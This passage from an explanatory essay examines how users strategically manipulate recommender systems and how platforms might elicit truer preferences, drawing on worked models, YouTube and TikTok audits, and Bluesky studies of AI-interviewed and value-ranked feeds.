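How much users need to trust the promise depends on what they stand to lose. In the two-group example, a minority member gains 0.3 points by watching mainstream content and loses about 0.35 if the promise is false. They will watch if they think the company is at least about 13% likely to keep its word. The user in the cat video example, who is certain that one cat video would otherwise fill the feed, has to be at least two thirds confident.

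A company's promise to ignore certain data is most believable when the data would be useless once users behaved truthfully, because the company would then gain nothing by secretly using them. For example, if the majority and the minority really do like mainstream content equally, viewing it doesn't reveal which group a truthful user belongs to. If the majority liked 90% of it and the minority only 60%, the data would help to tell them apart, and the company would be tempted to break its promise. Before users start behaving truthfully, however, even data that will become useless look valuable to the company and to anyone who suspects it of cheating.

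Companies that profit from attention have other reasons to use whatever they know about users. Users who doubt a company's promise about which behaviour will count can still use incognito windows or separate accounts.

Outside checks could make promises more believable. Under the DSA, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data. They must also explain the design and workings of their recommender systems to regulators on request. An auditor could test a promise by creating pairs of accounts with identical histories, having one account in each pair watch cat videos in the mode that supposedly doesn't count, and then comparing the pair's feeds. The auditor would need many pairs, because even identical accounts can receive different videos by chance.

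## Gathering better information about preferences

Companies can also look for evidence of users' preferences that is less distorted by strategic behaviour. They can change what new users see, or ask people directly what they want. Both approaches can work, but users may have to sit through content they dislike or spend time explaining their preferences.

### What to show new users first

The third remedy Haupt and colleagues propose is to redesign the cold start. The recommender would change how much of each type of content it shows based on its *quality* and *informativeness*. One type has higher quality than another if every group likes it at least as much. It is more informative if the groups' tastes for it are further apart in both directions. Suppose one group likes 40% of travel videos and 10% of chess videos, while a second group likes 60% of travel videos and 90% of chess videos.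 Chess is more informative, because someone who watches a lot of it probably belongs to the second group.

Proposition 4.10 treats the quality and informativeness of content separately. If the company replaces one type of content with a higher-quality type, and users consume the new type just as they consumed the old one, they enjoy the cold start at least as much as before. If it replaces one type with a more informative type, and users are truthful, later recommendations improve. The proposition doesn't cover users who change their strategy when the content changes.

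The proof of the second part also includes the claim that the recommender would recognise every group more often, which isn't guaranteed. If the old content revealed nothing about users' groups, the recommender would serve everyone the majority's favourite, and no majority member would get the wrong content. Better evidence would raise the average, but the recommender would mistake some majority members for minority members.

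The quality of a recommendation often conflicts with how much it reveals about the user. In the two-group example, both groups like 90% of cat videos, so a truthful user's response to one doesn't reveal which group they belong to. Responses to football and opera reveal much more, but each bores one of the groups.

In the bad equilibrium, each type makes up a third of the cold start. A minority member gives up 0.30 points by avoiding cat videos and gains about 0.35 from better recommendations later. Now suppose the company shows 20% football, 20% cat videos and 60% opera. If the recommender keeps its rule, avoiding cat videos costs 0.18 points and gains

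1.8 × (1 − e^(−0.18)) × e^(−0.54) ≈ 0.173

The three factors are the value of the right recommendation, the chance of watching at least one cat video and the chance of watching no opera. The gain has fallen because there are fewer cat videos to mislead the recommender, and because 42% of minority members, up from 26%, now identify themselves by watching some opera.

Real people would hardly notice a difference of 0.007 points. The recommender would also have reason to change its rule. If minority members kept avoiding cat videos, the users with empty records would include majority members (37% of all users) and minority members (26%). The recommender would do better to serve football to this whole group, so avoiding cat videos would no longer protect anyone. Once minority members watched cat videos, the recommender would learn that they like them and could adopt the better rule.

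| Cold start and equilibrium | Minority | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds, bad equilibrium | 2.10 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
| 60% opera, truthful equilibrium | 2.52 | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Equal thirds, truthful equilibrium | 2.40 | 2.49 | 2.45 |

The extra opera hurts majority members, who like none of it. They get 0.38 points from the cold start, compared with 0.63 when they are truthful and the shares are equal. Nobody in the model can leave, but on a real platform many football fans might. The company could go back to equal shares once its records were accurate, because the truthful equilibrium also exists with equal shares.

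Knowing which content is informative is harder. In the bad equilibrium, the company would infer from its records that the majority likes all cat videos and the minority likes none, so cat videos would seem as informative as football. If the company then made cat videos 60% of the cold start, and football and opera 20% each, a minority member would be more tempted to avoid cat videos, losing 0.54 points but gaining 0.63 by doing so.

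Haupt and colleagues state in Proposition 4.7 that being able to change the cold start can't lower welfare. As with promises to ignore data, this is true if the company foresees the results, but not if it is naive. A company can also try extra exposure on established users. In the sleep-reminder experiment, such users' feeds changed after a few unfamiliar videos.

### Separating taste from viewing

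Explicit feedback is what people deliberately tell a system, for example with a button, a rating or a written request. Haupt and colleagues point out that it means users don't have to choose between watching what they like now and protecting later recommendations. Suppose the system in the earlier ten-video example ignores viewing and learns only from buttons. The cat lover can watch the cat video, press "not interested" and still get nine varied videos. That gives them 39 points, compared with 36 if they skip the cat video.

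People sometimes watch videos they don't want. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers (2025)* examines KuaiRand, a dataset of short-video use that separately records when people flag a video as unwanted. Some flagged videos had long viewing times. A recommender that used only viewing time would count these as successes.

Haupt and colleagues also say that a recommender can interpret explicit feedback without worrying about strategy. This seems wrong, because the cat lover who presses "not interested" no longer gives up any enjoyment, but the recommender still records misleading evidence that they dislike cats. Buttons even make it easier to mislead the system, since the user gives up 3 points by skipping the video but almost nothing by pressing a button.

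In their own survey, for example, one TikTok user described "liking" more animal and comedy videos whenever the feed got too dark. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, someone suggested that marking many similar posts "not interested" might bring up more niche content. That person may have had nothing against the posts they marked.

Users mislead recommender systems partly because one button has to express several things. Someone who enjoyed a cat video but doesn't want more of them can't say both with a single button. If an app asked separately "Did you enjoy this?" and "Do you want more like it?", that person could answer yes to the first and no to the second. They would have little reason to mislead a system that acted on both answers.

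### How well feedback buttons work

Buttons are useful only if the platform responds to them, and many users doubt that it does. In 2022, researchers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with volunteers. As Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) describe in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, the volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggestion. Pressing it could also press one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, which the researchers assigned at random. "Don't recommend channel" worked best, but many volunteers thought that the controls did little and that getting results took sustained effort.

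The volunteers could undo their own feedback by continuing to watch similar videos. In August 2022, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the political left or the alt-right, and then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic using a single method. The table gives the average change in the topic's share of the first ten homepage recommendations.

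| What the account did | Change in unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| Pressed "not interested" on recommended videos | −88% |
| Deleted watched videos from its history | −77% |
| Pressed "don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Disliked videos it had already watched | −45% |
| Watched politically neutral news | −38% |
| Opened recommended videos and disliked them | −30% |
| Only refreshed the page | +32% |

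Only "not interested" and "don't recommend channel" produced statistically significant reductions for all four topics. No method had a significant effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five accounts per topic and method, but "not interested" had a large advantage on the homepage.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults, and estimate that 44% of adult YouTube users in the United States did not know about the "not interested" button. People who had used "don't recommend channel" on unwanted videos rated its effectiveness 4.1 out of 5 on average, while those who had used "not interested" rated it 3.4. Perhaps the effect of rejecting a channel is easier to see. The channels that the accounts rejected almost disappeared, although other channels on the same topic remained.

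In a more recent audit of TikTok's mobile app, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could test different behavior on identical accounts. They first built up an interest in cooking on one account, then copied it. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that pressed "not interested", about the same as for an account with no known interests.

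The last group watched each cooking video before pressing the button. So on TikTok, a stated lack of interest can outweigh viewing, as a strategic user would hope. The cat lover could watch a cat video and then use the button to keep the feed varied. But the button seems too strong for someone who wants an occasional cat video, because it removed nearly all the interest the accounts had built up.

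Kaplan and colleagues then ran the comparison five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The "not interested" button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, and the two methods did about equally well in the rest. Some accounts then went back to watching the topic. Among those that had been skipping, it returned significantly in 11 of 15 runs, including all five for cooking. This happened less often among those that had used the button.

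A relapse isn't necessarily a mistake, since people change their minds, but it is a problem for someone trying to give up betting videos, who may watch one in a weak moment and then have to start again. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

### When the algorithm knows what users want

Better information won't help users much if the company doesn't want to use it for their benefit. In Shirali's model, introduced earlier, the algorithm has an accurate description of how each kind of user behaves and soon identifies which kind it is serving, but it recommends whatever holds the user's attention longest.

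The listener described earlier wants calm music while working but also likes a distracting singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 points to them and the singer 8, but the singer keeps them listening twice as long. Other listeners prefer the singer.

If each group refuses the other's music, the algorithm opens with calm music only when working listeners make up more than two thirds of sessions. They then get what they want without refusing anything. Otherwise, the algorithm opens with the singer, and working listeners have to refuse her music to show that they prefer calm music. People who like less common or less gripping music therefore have to do more to get it.

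Shirali represents the listener's foresight with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A point on the next item is worth γ points now, a point on the one after that is worth γ², and so on. The listener can always accept the singer or refuse once and then get calm music:

- Accept: 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ)
- Refuse: 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ/(1 − γ)

Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8, which means that the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is more than 5. This horizon is roughly the number of items that the listener takes into account. A listener with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the singer and loses 2 points on every item, however long the session lasts.

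Now add a button that costs the listener 1 point of effort and has no direct benefit. The listener can press it when the singer comes up and still accept the singer almost half the time. The first item is now worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 points instead of 0. Pressing the button is better than always accepting the singer if

3 + 10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

which is true when γ is above 5/7. The necessary horizon falls from 5 items to 3.5.

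Even with the button, the listener has to be ready to refuse the singer more than half the time. Otherwise, the algorithm would offer the singer even when the button shows that the listener wants calm music, because the singer would hold their attention longer on average. The button lets the listener show what they want with less effort, but the algorithm has an incentive to act on that information only because the listener would otherwise refuse the singer.

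A signal that takes effort to send helps least with the most gripping content. If the singer held the listener's attention five times as long as calm music, the listener could accept only a fifth of the singer's songs, and the horizon would fall only to 4.7. The signal can also fail because it takes too much effort. In the original example, a button that took 4 points of effort to use would not help at all, which is a good reason not to hide the button in a menu.

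The TikTok audit suggests that the model is too pessimistic in one respect, because TikTok seems to give some weight to what people say they want. The automated accounts watched the cooking videos before pressing "not interested", so an algorithm based only on viewing time would have kept recommending them.

### Asking people to describe a feed

With language models, a system can build a feed from a written description, so it has less need to infer tastes from behaviour. But a good description is difficult to write. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested whether an interview helps. An AI interviewer asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what kinds of posts the person likes or wants to avoid. One participant asked for sports news, and the feed built from their original description was mostly soccer. The interview revealed that they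 meant American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts.

All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to the interview and the other half to write a second description with only a list of things to consider. For each participant, a language model built one feed from the first description and one from the second, using real posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose or build their own feeds. Participants rated 20 posts from each feed and then compared the two.

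| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with a list of things to consider | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions, and disliked 22% instead of 28%. The written guidance made no significant difference to their preferences or their ratings, so the improvement probably came from the interview and not from having a second try.

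The interview took longer than writing with the guidance, but it did not feel more demanding, and people found it slightly less frustrating. It also seems to have made them pickier, since they gave lower ratings to the posts in their original feeds than the other group did. Some thought the interview had made their feed too narrow or repetitive, which can happen when a person describes an ideal post in such detail that few real posts fit.

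These feeds ranked posts only by how well they matched the description, so opening a post about cats would not have changed the rest of the feed. But a feed like this can't learn from behaviour when the description is wrong or out of date, and the study was too short to show how often that happens.

### Keeping a feed up to date

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, designed to keep what people say they want in line with what they see. Users list what they want to see more of or avoid, and Compass occasionally asks them questions while they watch. For example, if someone dislikes a video-game clip after watching several, Compass might suggest adding video games to their avoid list.

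The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version in which users had to update their lists and adjust their feeds themselves. Fifteen people used one version or the other for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Measure | Compass (8 people) | Simpler version (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that matched what users wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
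| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

People using the simpler version rarely adjusted their feeds, and one forgot that it existed. Compass users rated their control over the feed higher, but the two groups found their versions about equally easy to use and did not clearly differ in how much unwanted content they saw. The groups were very small, and the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and word of mouth, so it is uncertain how large the benefit would be on a wider scale.

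Compass achieves much of this by acting strategically on the user's behalf. If too few videos match something the user wants, it searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them. It also inserts matching videos directly into the feed. The user gets a better feed without watching videos just to influence the recommendations, but YouTube's records fill up with views and likes that didn't come from the user. A company that studied those records could badly misjudge what the user watched and enjoyed. If YouTube accepted the user's list directly, Compass would not need to fake this activity.

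### Which controls people use

People also differ in how they like to express their preferences. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a system for Bluesky that combines several kinds of control. After a first study with seven people, they asked ten people to try three versions. The first had only buttons for preferring or avoiding a post. The second added keyword filters, written requests and a visible list of preferences. The third added topic labels on each post, adjustable weights, explanations and a history that users could reverse.

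Buttons alone didn't show why someone had reacted to a post. One person rejected posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Another pressed "prefer" on a post they didn't care about because they wanted more from its publisher and had no better way to ask for that. The second case is strategic explicit feedback, and it happened in a system designed to do what its users asked.

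Better controls can remove that reason to mislead the system. In the third version, users could click the part of a post they meant. One participant saw that a post had labels for both Elon Musk and podcasts, and wanted more of one and less of the other. But users still found some reasons hard to express, such as wanting more variety or wanting to avoid sources they did not trust.

Some people also limited the feedback they gave. After seeing how much a button changed the feed, one participant decided to avoid its strongest setting. This is similar to skipping a cat video for fear of being shown too many, but the participant was withholding an opinion rather than giving up a video.

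Four of the ten participants found a simpler version more demanding than a richer one, because mistakes were harder to correct. However, five agreed that the controls in the richest version got in the way of reading, compared with one for the simplest. When all the controls were available, nine still used the buttons on posts and four made a written request. Participants mostly wanted to react quickly while reading and occasionally visit the full list to correct errors.

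Participants also expected to cause some of those errors themselves. A rule made in haste can stop matching what the user wants, and several such rules can combine in unexpected ways. Goyal and colleagues call the resulting work "preference debt". The sessions lasted about 75 minutes, so they could show why people expected this work but not how much of it would build up over months.

### Choosing among several algorithms

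A user who doesn't want to write a description or manage a list can choose a feed that someone else made. Bluesky offers tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, according to Popowski and colleagues. Barua and colleagues note that only a small fraction of users on platforms with custom feeds ever build their own. Everyone else must therefore get most of the benefit from choosing well among existing feeds.

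Separate feeds help strategic users most if behaviour in one does not affect the others. In the ten-video example, a user could watch one cat video in a cat feed and nine videos in a varied feed, for 39 points. If both feeds learned from the same history, the user would still have a reason to skip the cat video.

People also need to know what they are choosing. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users rank their own X feeds by values such as caring, achievement and novelty. A language model identifies the values each post expresses, and the weight the user gives each value determines which posts rise or fall.

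In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw two unlabeled feeds side by side, the ordinary one and one ranked by their values, and had to identify which was which. They could, but it became harder as they combined more values. The two orders were almost unrelated, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.06 across 188 feeds (1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones). So people can get a very different feed by moving a few sliders, but may struggle to tell whether a complicated setting does what they intended.

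In *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) propose letting people choose among independently audited algorithms, adjust them and compare the resulting feeds side by side. People could then judge a feed by its posts instead of its description. They have not tested these ideas.

### Effort and benefit

After the AI interview, someone who reads 50 posts a day would see roughly three more posts they like and three fewer they dislike. If that lasted for months, it would easily justify the time spent on the interview. However, the interview would not be worth the time if the description of their preferences needed frequent correction.

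People also care more about some feeds than others. One participant in the Pilot study would put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but little into one about travel or food. Five of the ten participants thought this kind of work conflicted with their reasons for opening a feed. A platform that relied entirely on careful instructions would therefore get the most information from its most diligent users, and it would still have to use behaviour to learn what everyone else prefers.

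A company can correct some mistakes by asking a small sample of users one question each. In the bad equilibrium of the two-group example, the recommender estimates that users like 55% of mainstream content on average, when they like 90%. Suppose the company showed one cat video to each of 100 randomly chosen users, asked whether they enjoyed it, and promised not to use the answers for their own recommendations. If they all answered truthfully, about 90 would say yes, and 95% of such surveys would give a figure between about 84 and 96. Any result in that range would show that the recommender had badly underestimated how much users like mainstream content.

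Barua and colleagues observe that in-feed surveys are usually too sparse to reveal what each person wants. This survey would need only an average across users, though the company would still have to account for people who ignore the question or don't believe the promise.
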